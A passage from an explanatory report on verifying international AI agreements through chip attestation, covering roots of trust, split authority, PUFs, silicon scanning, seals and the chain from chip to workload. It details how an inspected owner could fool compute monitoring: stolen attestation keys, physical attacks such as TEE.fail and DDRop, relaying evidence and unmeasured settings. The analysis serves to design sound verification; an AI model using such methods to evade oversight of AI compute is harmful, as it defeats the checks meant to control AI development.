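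Most cross-vendor designs assume mutual recognition, in which each vendor vouches only for its own chips. This limits the harm a dishonest vendor can do, since Huawei cannot use its root to vouch for an NVIDIA GPU. But it does not protect a party inspecting a cluster of Huawei chips if Huawei itself is dishonest.

With split authority, the parties must decide how many authorities have to agree. If a report needs support from t of n authorities, t dishonest ones can forge a report and n − t + 1 can block a valid one. If two rivals run one authority each, requiring both to agree stops either from forging a report alone but lets either block the other's valid reports. Requiring only one prevents this blocking but lets either rival forge a report.

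### The argument for a common root

The argument that rivals need a common root has four premises.

1. Evidence is worth no more than the key that signs it.
2. The vendor creates or certifies that key.
3. Whoever can certify keys can produce valid reports for software that never ran.
4. A state will not accept that power in a rival's vendor.

If all four are true, neither side will believe evidence that ends at the other's root, so they need a root that both accept. Designs such as DHTee use a translator to let devices with unrelated roots verify one another without a shared root. This works as engineering, but it answers much less of the argument than it seems to.

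Attestation evidence depends on the key that signs it. Without a certificate chain, Gloria Z writes, "all we know is that some key signed the hash". A translator hides the vendor's key from the relying party but still uses it to check the report, so the result can be false if either the vendor or the translator is dishonest. An inspecting party could also confirm a report another way, such as by repeating the computation elsewhere, but it would then be relying on that computation rather than on the report.

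Vendors create or certify the keys in the chips now on sale. DHTee partly avoids this dependence by enrolling devices through a physical connection. The nodes read each public key from the device, so they need no certificate and the vendor can no longer add keys whenever it likes. However, the vendor still designed the circuit that holds the key, and if it put the secret into the chip during manufacture, it could have kept a copy. Baker and colleagues list secure key generation among the difficulties of relying on an untrusted designer. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, asks whether inspecting a chip can show that its embedded keys are trustworthy.

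A vendor needs only its control over certificates to forge evidence, because it can certify a key that isn't in any chip and use that key to sign any report. A translator doesn't prevent this, no matter how many of its nodes are honest.

This power helps a cheating owner only if the vendor cooperates, so the fourth premise depends on who is inspecting whom. The owner also worries that the vendor might give the inspecting side hidden access to the chips.

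| Inspection | Could the owner's government make the vendor vouch for false evidence? | Could the inspecting government make the vendor provide hidden access? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States inspects NVIDIA chips in China | Unlikely | Yes |
| The United States inspects Huawei chips in China | Yes | Unlikely |
| China inspects NVIDIA chips in the United States | Yes | Unlikely |

A vendor that answers to one of the two governments always leaves the other exposed, as the dispute over alleged backdoors in NVIDIA's H20 showed. A vendor in a third country could satisfy both if neither could pressure it, but the leading accelerators come mostly from American and Chinese companies.

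The four premises therefore give rivals good reason to reject a root of trust that the other side controls. They do not prove that the rivals need a common root, because the two sides could also split the authority or do without trusted chips. A translator offers only mutual recognition, which works when each side already trusts the other's vendor.

### Adding a second signature

Businesses also dislike depending on one chip vendor, and several designs add a second root of trust to try to reduce that dependence. Shang, Lin and colleagues (2024) combine a processor's TEE with a TPM in *CCxTrust*. They call the TEE's root a "black box", because users cannot inspect or control it, and the TPM's root a "white box".

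In CCxTrust, the owner of a cluster runs its own certificate authority. A new server joins as follows.

1. The server sends the authority its TEE measurements, details of its running software and its identity credentials.
2. The authority compares the TEE's report with the expected values.
3. If they match, the authority issues an identity certificate and a master secret, which the server's TPM stores.
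4. From then on, other parties check the TEE's signature directly, without following the certificate chain back to the vendor.

The authority repeats its checks periodically and can revoke a server's certificate. The TEE and the TPM also produce a combined report, which stops an attacker from pairing a genuine report from one machine with a false one from another.

Shang and colleagues built a prototype on a server with AMD SEV-SNP. They report that combined attestation was 24 per cent more efficient, while their TPM, adapted for protected virtual machines, performed about 16 per cent worse than a standard one. They assume that the TEE hardware and the TPM are sound, and they do not consider side channels.

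CCxTrust puts the cluster's owner in control of the new certificate authority. This is a problem for an inspection, because the owner might lie and could use the authority to certify false claims. CCxTrust also still depends on AMD, because the authority relies on a report from AMD's hardware when it first admits a server.

A design that the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, or CNCF, published in October 2025 could give the second root to an outsider. The physical TPM generates its own attestation key and never releases the private part. A third-party authority certifies the public part. Each time a protected virtual machine starts, a software TPM inside it obtains a certificate for a fresh key, so the attestation verifier follows this chain:

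authority → physical TPM's key → software TPM's key → report

The verifier can combine this report with the processor's own evidence. The system runs in production on Hygon's CSV, and its developers are extending it to AMD and Intel. It is a working example of split authority on a Chinese processor, but it serves business customers and does not include accelerators.

If the verifier requires both reports, someone with only the vendor's key can no longer forge a complete set of evidence. The second signature offers much less protection if the vendor built the processor to report false measurements. A TPM only records the hashes that other components send it, so it would sign the false measurements too. The software TPM here also runs inside the TEE that the inspecting party doubts.

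### A root in the chip's physical structure

JANUS, the design in *Teamwork Makes TEE Work*, adds a root of trust that no vendor chooses. It uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny, uncontrollable manufacturing variations. The same input, called a challenge, produces a different response on every chip, and even the manufacturer cannot predict the response.

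Most products that contain a PUF use it to generate a secret key. Anyone who obtains that key can still impersonate the chip, so JANUS puts the measurement itself through the PUF:

R = PUF(M)

M is the ordinary measurement of the software and R is the chip's response to it. During setup, a service called the Attestation Manager records a hash of R on a ledger, together with the chip's identifiers. The chip's later responses must match this record. Someone who has copied the vendor's key still cannot produce R, and opening the chip to look for secrets would damage the PUF.

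JANUS also distributes verification. The participants run a ledger, and programs on it verify reports and keep summaries of past sessions so that others can audit old results. If the ledger is unavailable, two devices can attest to each other directly.

The prototype connected a Dell server with Intel SGX to a small NXP board with Arm TrustZone. Direct attestation took about 5 milliseconds on the server and 510 on the board, and each check on the ledger took about 8 to 30 milliseconds. The server's PUF was on a separate circuit board, so the experiment tested the protocol but not a processor with its own PUF. That integration would require changes to processors and GPUs, and the paper leaves it to future work.

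JANUS helps most against an outsider who has stolen a vendor's key. Its threat model assumes that the attester is honest, which an inspecting party cannot assume about a rival's servers. The PUF also depends on the TEE for the data it signs. If a dishonest TEE supplied the measurement of approved software while running something else, the PUF would still return the response on record.

The vendor also keeps some power, because outsiders see only a PUF's challenges and responses. It could install a circuit that imitates a PUF but whose answers it can predict. Both sides would also have to trust the Attestation Manager during setup. The paper suggests that "any global service providers" could run it, but rivals would find it about as hard to agree on a provider as on a common root.

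Because R differs from chip to chip, nobody can calculate the expected value from the software's source code. A cluster of 10,000 chips running the same program would need 10,000 recorded values, and every update to the program would change all of them.

### Open designs and control of firmware

Another approach is to publish the root of trust's design so both sides can examine it. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is an open-source block that chipmakers can build into processors and accelerators. It measures the firmware as the chip starts and gives the chip an identity.

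An open design would let Chinese and American engineers search the same circuit for backdoors, which no closed design allows. It would also give them a small, dedicated security component to check. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that security experts favoured such components, but that leading AI chips, including NVIDIA's, put their security functions in a processor that also handles other tasks.

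But publishing a design doesn't prove that a particular chip contains it. Baker and colleagues warn that the open root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not in control of it. An open design also doesn't change the argument about certificates, because somebody still has to certify the key inside each finished chip. If the vendor does this, it can still certify keys that aren't in any chip.

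Vendors can also change the firmware on chips already in use, since a chip normally accepts any update its designer has signed. An inspecting party might approve one version and later find that another has replaced it. Baker and colleagues conclude that agreements with an untrusted designer would need a secure way to revoke its signing keys. Many cryptographic systems already support revocation.

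After revocation, someone else has to approve new firmware. If the inspecting party did this, the vendor could no longer introduce a version without its knowledge. But the owner would be letting a rival decide what its chips run, and the rival could delay an urgent security fix or approve firmware that harmed the owner. Baker and colleagues describe a milder compromise for a related idea, chips that need regular licences to keep working. The owner's own chips would issue the licences while the inspecting party watched, giving it "visibility but not veto power". A similar arrangement for firmware would reveal an unapproved version but not block it.

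Transferring approval would not affect the first code that runs on a chip, because manufacturers often build it in permanently. If that code is malicious, it can hide itself from later measurements, so an inspecting party would have to examine the memory that stores it.

It would also need reference values that did not come from the designer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could create them jointly by simulating a correct start-up inside a TEE that keeps the owner's code secret. But they point out that TEEs are only secure on hardware that the inspecting party has other reasons to trust. The two sides would therefore need at least one trustworthy machine before they could show that the others were trustworthy.

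### Checking the silicon itself

All these designs assume that the hardware is what its maker says it is. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem for TEEs in AI governance is that hardware is hard to audit. If rivals could verify the chips themselves, they would depend much less on anyone's certificates.

The concern is a hardware Trojan, a hidden change that makes a chip depart from its specification and can undermine everything that runs on it. Baker and colleagues describe how an inspecting party might look for one in a random sample of chips. It would have to establish three things:

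- that the manufactured chip matches the layout its designer disclosed;
- that the layout matches the disclosed circuit;
- that the circuit itself contains no backdoor.

The semiconductor industry already compares chips with their layouts to investigate faulty products and patent disputes. Technicians remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. Software can then reconstruct the circuit from the images. The alternative is to run the designer's software again and see whether it produces the same layout, but that can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for one design, and the output may vary between runs.

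Scanning destroys the chip, so inspectors never test the chips that go on to do the work. They have to infer the condition of those chips from the sample. If a cluster has N chips, of which k have been altered, and inspectors scan n at random, their chance of picking at least one altered chip is roughly

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

If 100 GPUs in a cluster of 10,000 had been altered, the same share as in the earlier example of undeclared work, inspectors would have to scan about 295 GPUs for a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one altered GPU. The scans would destroy almost $9 million of hardware at $30,000 per GPU, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. If only 10 GPUs had been altered, inspectors would have to scan about 2,600, or about a quarter of the cluster. These figures assume that a scan never misses an alteration.

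Scanning a modern chip is also slow, because it can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres across. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the security component, or stripping many copies of the chip at once, each down to a different layer. The second method is faster but destroys many more chips.

Sampling works best when only some of the chips have been altered. If the designer put a backdoor into the original circuit, every chip will contain it and still match the disclosed design. Inspectors would then have to find it by studying the circuit. They could attack the design as a hostile expert would, or use formal verification to prove that parts of it behave correctly. Baker and colleagues note that formal verification takes a lot of labour on complex hardware, though AI may reduce it. Hardware security researchers have paid more attention to dishonest manufacturers than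 to dishonest designers, and an inspecting party may face both.

The designer would have to disclose a good deal about its chips for any of this to work. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so it would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors study them. Baker and colleagues reply that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading designs, so disclosure would give away less than it appears to. That argument may not persuade a company whose newest design is still secret.

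*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available countermeasures from design through manufacturing and finds that none is sufficient alone. It recommends combining several and applying the strictest checks to the most critical chips. Neutral verification bodies and methods of sharing data confidentially could help with the industry's secrecy. Cankaya and colleagues conclude from this review that a highly capable adversary could introduce a hidden change during design, fabrication or packaging, and that no software update could remove it afterwards.

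Inspecting finished chips comes late in the process. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of hardware Trojans mainly in early design and manufacturing. Inspectors could also watch production, which would be easier because the industry is concentrated. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need, which makes it feasible to track each new chip from fabrication to installation. Tracking would make it harder to swap a chip after inspection, but it would not reveal a backdoor in the original design. Chips that China packages at home would need separate monitoring.

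Even a government with no rival to satisfy struggles to get chips it fully trusts. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concludes that, as long as foreign companies lead in manufacturing, the US military can buy "trusted" chips or the most advanced ones, but not chips that are both. An AI agreement would need chips that are both, since it would by definition cover the most advanced accelerators.

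Chips already in data centres are an even harder case, because nobody monitored their production and their flaws may be permanent. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly NVIDIA's data-centre shipments for 2023, would cost $120 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that one kind of new, purpose-built chip, which could run finished models but not train them, would take at least two years to reach mass production.

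Scanning and production monitoring could therefore make large-scale tampering risky for a vendor without relying on the vendor's word. They are much weaker against a capable state that needs to alter only a few chips or that controls the original design.

### Inspection without a trusted chip

Cankaya and colleagues designed their traffic-hashing device so that the two sides never have to trust the same processor. Each side supplies some of the parts and can watch what the other side's parts do.

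The inspecting party's processor, for example, hashes the data centre's traffic and sends the hashes over an optical fibre. The owner worries that the processor might also send secrets. A passive splitter, which divides the light and contains no processor, gives the owner a copy of everything on the fibre. The owner knows what the traffic was, so it can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that the processor sent nothing else.

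The device also needs random numbers, which it writes over parts of network messages where the owner could hide information. Neither side would accept numbers that the other had chosen, so they generate them together. Each side commits to a secret number, a or b, before seeing the other's. They then reveal both and combine them bit by bit:

r = a ⊕ b

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of r is 1 if the corresponding bits of a and b differ, and 0 if they match. If at least one side chose its number at random, r is random too, and the other side cannot control it.

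The device does not depend on a vendor's certificate, so the argument for a common root does not apply to it. However, nobody has yet built such a device, and it would need physical monitoring of the site to ensure that no traffic takes another route. To allow the hashes to be checked, the owner would later send the original data to a separate cluster, which would repeat selected computations without showing the data to the inspecting party. The parties would then have to decide whether to trust that cluster's hardware, though it would have far fewer chips. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two sides could control the cluster's connections with similar devices instead of trusting its processors.

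## When the device giving the evidence is compromised

Even if two rivals agreed on whose root of trust to accept, the owner being inspected would still have the chips in its building and could attack them there. A compromised attester is a device whose evidence passes every check even though the machine doing the work is not running the software the evidence describes.

### Three ways for bad evidence to pass

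In each case below, the nonce is fresh, the certificates lead to the vendor's root and the measurement matches the reference value. The attestation verifier's standard checks therefore cannot reveal the problem.

| What happened | What is wrong with the evidence | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner stole an attestation key | It is valid but false | A revocation list, once someone has discovered the theft; the same key in use in two places; physical signs of tampering |
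| Someone subverted the software after the chip measured it | It is true but out of date | A minimum software version, if the flaw is known; checks that measured software makes while the machine runs |
| A genuine device answered for another one | It is true of the wrong machine | Chip identifiers, if one chip answers for several machines; an inspector on site who matches each machine to its key |

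An owner that has stolen a chip's key can sign any report, including one with a new nonce and the measurement of approved software, even while the chip is switched off. A dishonest vendor could get the same result by certifying a key that was never in a chip, but theft works even if the vendor is honest and unaware of it.

When someone compromises software after launch, the signing key stays safe and the chip still correctly reports what was launched. Gloria Z points out that a compromised operating system kernel could alter programs, swap the libraries they use or change configuration files after the machine has started. Asking for new evidence doesn't reveal these changes, because the chip signs the same launch measurement again. Measured software can keep checking the machine while it runs, but a compromised kernel may be able to disable those checks.

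An owner may not need to break in if the measurement leaves out a setting that matters. The security company Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such gaps in its audit of WhatsApp's TEE-based AI service. For example, if the measurement doesn't include a switch that turns logging off, the owner can use it without changing the evidence.

The problem of one device supplying evidence for another became prominent in July 2026. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the encryption that protects web connections. A client could verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the problem. The flaw affected real products, including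 Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp. The IETF group working on the standard is now using formal verification.

During an inspection, the owner could use some approved servers to answer challenges meant for machines that run something else. Requiring every chip to identify itself would make this expensive, because answering for 10,000 machines would take 10,000 genuine chips. But an owner willing to leave some approved chips idle could still use them to answer for others nearby, since location checks accurate to 20 miles cannot tell two neighboring racks apart.

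### The vulnerability record

Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Intel's Platform Security Report (2026) gives newer figures, but only for firmware, covering 2023 to 2025.

| Firmware | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 55, of which AMD found 36 itself | 31, of which Intel found 26 itself |
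| Root of trust | 85, of which AMD found 72 itself | 12, all of which Intel found itself |

Intel uses these numbers to advertise its chips, but they are a poor measure of which company's chips are safer. The two vendors found 146 of the 183 flaws themselves, so a company that searches harder will have a higher count. Intel also acknowledges that AMD's security processor does many jobs that Intel's security engines do not.

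Accelerators also have vulnerabilities. Intel's 2024 product security report counted 18 in NVIDIA's GPUs, all high severity, and listed 78 AMD vulnerabilities with no fix planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel roasts AMD and Nvidia in its latest product security report*.

Gloria Z argues that finding many vulnerabilities in an approach does not prove that it is fundamentally broken, since all complex systems have bugs. Some products have also become more secure. Baker and colleagues note that people routinely bypassed the iPhone's start-up protections in the early 2010s, but that publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is years out of date. But individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading companies' security hardware, and a state would have far more money and time. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel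 TPM that had a high security certification.

Counts like Intel's may also leave out physical attacks, which matter most in an inspection. Vendors' replies to several disclosures show that they do not always treat such attacks as vulnerabilities in their products.

- TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed in October 2025, broke the secrecy of attestation keys on Intel server processors and of encrypted data in use on AMD ones; Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD (2025) planned no mitigations.
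- WireTap and Battering RAM, two slightly earlier disclosures, defeated SGX's protection on an older generation of Intel server processors, and Intel gave the same reply.
- Another disclosure undermined both the secrecy and the integrity of virtual machines under SEV-SNP, and AMD again planned no fix.
- A flaw described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* could let someone run their own code on the security processor that measures software and signs reports; AMD considered this outside its threat model too, but issued firmware fixes in December 2025.
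- DDRop, which De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, disclosed in September 2026 after warning Intel and AMD, let a rogue virtual machine on Intel TDX pass attestation as an approved one.

DDRop shows that an owner can produce false evidence without stealing a key. The genuine chip signed a report that contained a false measurement. De Meulemeester and colleagues also showed that an attacker could read a protected virtual machine's memory on TDX without changing the machine's attestation status.

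The TEE.fail attack shows that a verifier may accept forged evidence. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post about networks that anyone can join with their own hardware, the researchers forged TDX evidence with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate". A verifier that compared the measurements with reference values would have rejected that evidence, but someone with the signing key could just as easily have inserted the approved values.

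The researchers also demonstrated the forgery against a program that checks Intel evidence on a test blockchain. A ledger such as DHTee's would be equally vulnerable.

### Why vendors exclude physical access

A threat model lists the attackers and attacks that a design is meant to resist. Vendors often leave physical attacks off this list because of who their customers are. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) explains that a TEE separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. In the cloud, these roles usually belong to the cloud company, the chipmaker and the customer, respectively.

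The cloud company has good commercial reasons to keep intruders away from its servers, and it can use locked cages and cameras to deter dishonest employees. The chipmaker can therefore concentrate on attacks through software. Stronger physical protection could also make the chips slower, and one hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to convince chip companies to give up performance for security.

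Even in the cloud, the exclusion is debatable. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who could get the brief access that DDRop requires, including rogue technicians, anyone who handles a server in transit, and authorities who can compel a company to open its data centre. Intel suggests that companies use certificates to show which machines they control, and therefore physically protect. This would help customers who trust the cloud company's physical security.

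In an inspection, the same certificates would confirm that the party the inspectors distrust controls the machines. That party runs the chips, controls the data, guards the building with its own staff, and can open a server at any time. Gloria Z considers stealing keys by physical means "relatively low-hanging fruit" under a treaty.

Accelerators are no safer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a RAND report's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

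*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides attackers into commercial companies, well-funded non-state groups, and states with specialised laboratories. It argues that even a state could not afford to dissect or modify thousands of chips individually. This is probably right for laboratory work, but TEE.fail and DDRop required only cheap equipment. An owner may not need to attack thousands of chips either. If the inspecting party does not require each chip to identify itself, the owner can use one stolen key to sign for any number of servers. Even if each chip must identify itself, an owner that wanted to misuse 100 GPUs, in servers with eight GPUs each, would have to compromise only 13 servers.

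### Whether a mix of vendors helps

Accepting several types of TEE may seem safer than depending on one, but that depends on how many of them must support a claim. Suppose an agreement accepts four types, and each has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that the owner can exploit. (The 5 per cent is only an illustration.)

If evidence from any one accepted type is enough, the owner has to break only one. The chance that at least one of the four is breakable is

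1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴ ≈ 18.5%

With ten types, the chance would rise to about 40 per cent. If all four types must independently support the same claim, the owner has to break every one of them, and the chance falls to

0.05⁴ = 0.00000625, or 0.000625%

Requiring any two of the four to agree would give a chance of about 1.4 per cent.

DHTee and most other designs for mixed hardware accept a device of any approved type, so each new type adds to the risk. An owner planning to cheat could also buy the weakest approved type. However, the 18.5 per cent applies to the agreement as a whole. For a cluster with only one type, the risk is still 5 per cent.

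These calculations assume that flaws are independent, so a flaw in one type of hardware doesn't make a flaw in another more likely. Known attacks give little support for this assumption. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD processors, and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop did too, although its consequences were worse on TDX. Vendors solve similar problems in similar ways, and none of their threat models treats the hardware's owner as an attacker.

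Even a small chance of a shared flaw would remove most of the benefit. If there were a 1 per cent chance that a single discovery would break all four types, the risk with all four required would be about 1 per cent, which is 1,600 times the risk if the flaws were independent.

A more basic obstacle for AI chips is that only NVIDIA can vouch for what an NVIDIA GPU loaded, because the GPU contains no independent root of trust from another company. The AMD or Intel processor in the same server can confirm that it received a passing report from the GPU, but not that the report is true. Designs with two roots of trust, such as CCxTrust, add the second signature to evidence about the processor, not the GPU.

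A server with processors and GPUs from different vendors can be easier to compromise than either part alone. The inspecting party needs honest evidence from both, so a flaw in either may be enough to deceive it. If each independently has a 5 per cent chance of such a flaw, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent. For example, SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail attackers could use keys extracted from processors to compromise NVIDIA's GPU protections as well.

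### Updates and revoked keys

Vendors have an established way to respond to firmware flaws. Intel calls its version Trusted Computing Base Recovery, after the set of components on which a machine's security depends. According to Intel's *Software Security Guidance*, Intel signs and releases corrected components, the owners of affected machines install them, and relying parties use attestation to check for the new version. In August 2026, Intel disclosed high-severity flaws in the software module that manages TDX and used firmware updates to address them (Intel, 2026).

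An inspecting party would have to decide how long to accept the old version. Gloria Z recommends treating machines without the update as insecure immediately. Under that rule, an honest owner would fail inspection until it had updated thousands of servers, possibly in the middle of a training run. A grace period would be fairer, but it would give a dishonest owner time to exploit a publicly known flaw.

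Updates cannot fix every weakness in a TEE. According to the post on permissionless TEEs, no change to the processor's internal code can fix the memory encryption that TEE.fail defeated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that some of a TEE's cryptographic methods are built into the hardware, so owners would have to replace the chips if one became obsolete.

When an update isn't possible, the verifier can reject the affected keys. Revoking a single key works well if someone knows it has leaked. A company that discovers a theft has good reason to report it, but an owner under inspection that stole a key from its own chip wouldn't report it. The vendor would have no reason to revoke the key, because the forged evidence looks normal.

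The verifier could instead reject every chip of a type with a known flaw. This would stop the forgeries but also reject honest evidence. After TEE.fail, this policy would have excluded every Intel processor with TDX from the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable onward. An agreement covering those machines could not then rely on attestation until their owners replaced them.

Better incentives might expose more flaws before an owner could use them. Baker and colleagues found that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to test their products. Rewards for reporting even the most serious hardware flaws seldom exceed $100,000, and NVIDIA had no reward programme when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. A state trying to hide a large training run could easily offer more for such a flaw.

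### Seals, cameras and tamper evidence

Even if software cannot stop an owner from opening its own servers, inspectors can try to detect it. Baker and colleagues suggest watching the hardware with security cameras that are hard to tamper with unnoticed. They also suggest putting separate monitoring devices in tamper-evident enclosures, which show visible damage if opened. Inspectors would routinely check a random sample of these. The owner's staff would accompany the inspectors throughout, as in nuclear arms control, to stop them from stealing secrets or damaging equipment.

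Some designs would also respond to an intrusion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed enclosure that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering and can permanently disable the chip. Its designers expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and that a high standard of physical protection could take several years to achieve. Owners might also object that a false alarm could destroy an expensive accelerator.

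Chipmakers are starting to build physical protection into some products. In *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, Amir (2026) reported in November that AMD is adding it to the silicon itself. The report pictures a Versal, which is a reconfigurable chip, so it does not establish that AMD's data-centre accelerators will have the same protection.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that an agreement should rely on tamper evidence instead of demanding tamper-proof chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes this approach, using seals and inspections to detect interference with nuclear material. Against companies and smaller groups, protections only need to make cheating cost more than complying. A state may be able to defeat any protection, so the aim is for its attack to leave traces that inspectors can find later.

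This is a more realistic standard, but inspectors would have to find the traces in time. In the earlier example, 100 GPUs could exceed a strict treaty threshold in a little under four months. Inspectors who came once a year might find the broken seals long after the model was finished.

The number of inspections would be large but manageable. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 servers if each server holds eight. If the owner had tampered with 13 of them, inspectors would have to check about 257 servers at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognise every broken seal. Four rounds a year would mean roughly 1,000 checks. Unlike scanning a chip, checking a seal does not destroy anything.

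Seals also cannot show what happened before inspectors attached them. Gloria Z warns that a state may have had physical access to the data centres before then and could have copied attestation keys. A later firmware update would give an AMD processor a new key, but this would not help if the owner had also obtained the permanent secrets from which the chip derives its keys. Tracking chips from the factory could prevent such theft, but only for new chips.

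## From a verified device to a verified workload

If every chip in a cluster reports its measurements correctly, nobody has stolen a key, and each report comes from the machine that does the work, then the evidence accurately shows how each machine started. An inspecting party also wants to know what the machine computed afterwards, but that depends on software, settings and files that the chip may never have measured.

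### The links between a chip and its workload

Take the claim that a server answered users' requests with an approved model. The inspecting party would have to establish seven things.

| Link | What has to be true | What can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor environment | The protected virtual machine started with approved firmware and an approved operating system | The processor's launch measurement |
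| Accelerator firmware | The GPU runs approved firmware in protected mode | The GPU's own report |
| Driver | The software that controls the GPU passes on the program's real instructions | The launch measurement, or measured software that checks the driver |
| Serving or training program | The program does what the owner says it does | A hash of the program, plus a review of its source code |
| Configuration | No setting changes what the program does | The measurement, if it covers the settings |
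| Model weights | The program loaded the declared model | A hash that measured software calculates when it loads the file |
| Data | The requests or training data are the ones the owner declared | Hashes or logs from measured software |

The hardware directly attests only the processor environment and the accelerator's firmware. Everything else depends on measured software that checks each item before using it. One missing check weakens whatever comes after it. For example, if an unmeasured setting can change the serving program, the inspecting party can't rely on that program's hash of the weights.

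### Settings outside the measurement

WhatsApp's private AI system shows how easily such gaps arise. It summarises users' messages inside a TEE, on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, so that not even WhatsApp's owner, Meta, can read them. Trail of Bits put 12 weeks of work into auditing the system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025).

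Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of them. The system loaded a settings file after the hardware took the measurement. A dishonest employee could have used a setting in that file to run hostile code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have passed. The measurement also left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have supplied false tables and gained access to protected memory.

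The system also accepted the firmware's reported patch level without checking AMD's certificate, so old firmware with known flaws could have passed as current. The evidence contained no nonce from the user's device, so someone who compromised a TEE once could have kept reusing its report to impersonate the service.

Meta fixed the two gaps in the measurement. A new start-up program checks the hardware tables, and any tampering with them now changes the measurement. For the settings, Meta added a filter that allows only safe characters and rejects variables known to be dangerous.

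The filter protects users from hostile code, but an inspector would also care about harmless-looking settings, such as the name of the model to load, that could pass the filter and still change the workload. Measuring every setting would solve this, but servers need different names and network addresses, so each would produce a different measurement. Someone has to decide which settings to measure, and an owner under inspection would have a reason to leave one out.

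Trail of Bits attributes the problems to implementation and deployment, not to the TEEs themselves, and expects them to recur in other systems. Meta fully fixed 16, partly fixed four, and deliberately left eight minor ones, explaining why. That outcome depended on Meta wanting its auditors to succeed. An owner that discovered a similar gap before an inspection might not disclose it, so the inspecting party would need its own audit, with access to the source code.

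### Joining the processor's evidence to the GPU's

A server with a protected GPU produces two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. A verifier has to check both and confirm that they come from the same server.

The chipmaker can verify the GPU and the processor together. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that checks a GPU's report along with the AMD or Intel processor's measurements. The customer gets a joint verdict, but NVIDIA issues it. The check typically happens once, at start-up, before the virtual machine receives any secrets.

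The protected virtual machine can also check its own GPU. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system in which Meta fetches reference values from NVIDIA in advance, and the host passes them to the virtual machine as it starts. The virtual machine requests the GPU's signed report and compares it with these values. It accepts only a hard-coded list of the firmware versions that Meta uses in its data centres, and it shuts down if any check fails.

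Outsiders may then never see the GPU's evidence. CORDE, a system described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026), works this way. It lets an AI agent send a user's data out of a TEE only after it has recorded the contents, the recipient and the reason in a log the user can read. A program inside the protected virtual machine checks the GPU, and the software that runs the model starts only if the GPU passes. Users check the processor's evidence, which covers the checking program, and rely on the service to check the GPU.

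The reasoning is sound but limited. A provider that removed the GPU check would change the processor's measurement, and users would notice. The arrangement could also save an inspector work in a cluster with several kinds of accelerator, because the inspector would read only the processors' evidence. But the inspector would have to review the checking program for each kind of accelerator, and would not learn which GPU had passed unless that program copied the GPU's identity into the signed evidence.

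In *PAL*M*, a framework for proving facts about AI models, the processor's signature covers the result of the GPU's attestation. An outside verifier can then check both attestations against reference values from Intel and NVIDIA. In the prototype, NVIDIA's own service checked the GPU.

Both reports can be valid even if a different GPU does the work. To keep the same GPU in use throughout, PAL*M relies on the encrypted session that the virtual machine and the GPU set up at the start. Its security proof uses the Tamarin Prover, a program that checks whether a protocol has specified security properties. The proof treats the virtual machine and its GPU as a single unit and doesn't model a change of GPU. PAL*M's threat model also excludes someone who physically swaps one GPU for another, which an owner under inspection could attempt.

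### From the measurement to the model

A model's weights are usually too large to include in the launch measurement, but CORDE shows how to cover them indirectly. The measured software image contains the expected hashes of the weights and the model's other files. After the machine starts, a loader downloads the files, calculates their hashes and lets the model run only if they match the expected ones. The launch measurement therefore identifies the model and would change if another model were used. An inspecting party could compare the expected hashes with those of the model its evaluators tested.

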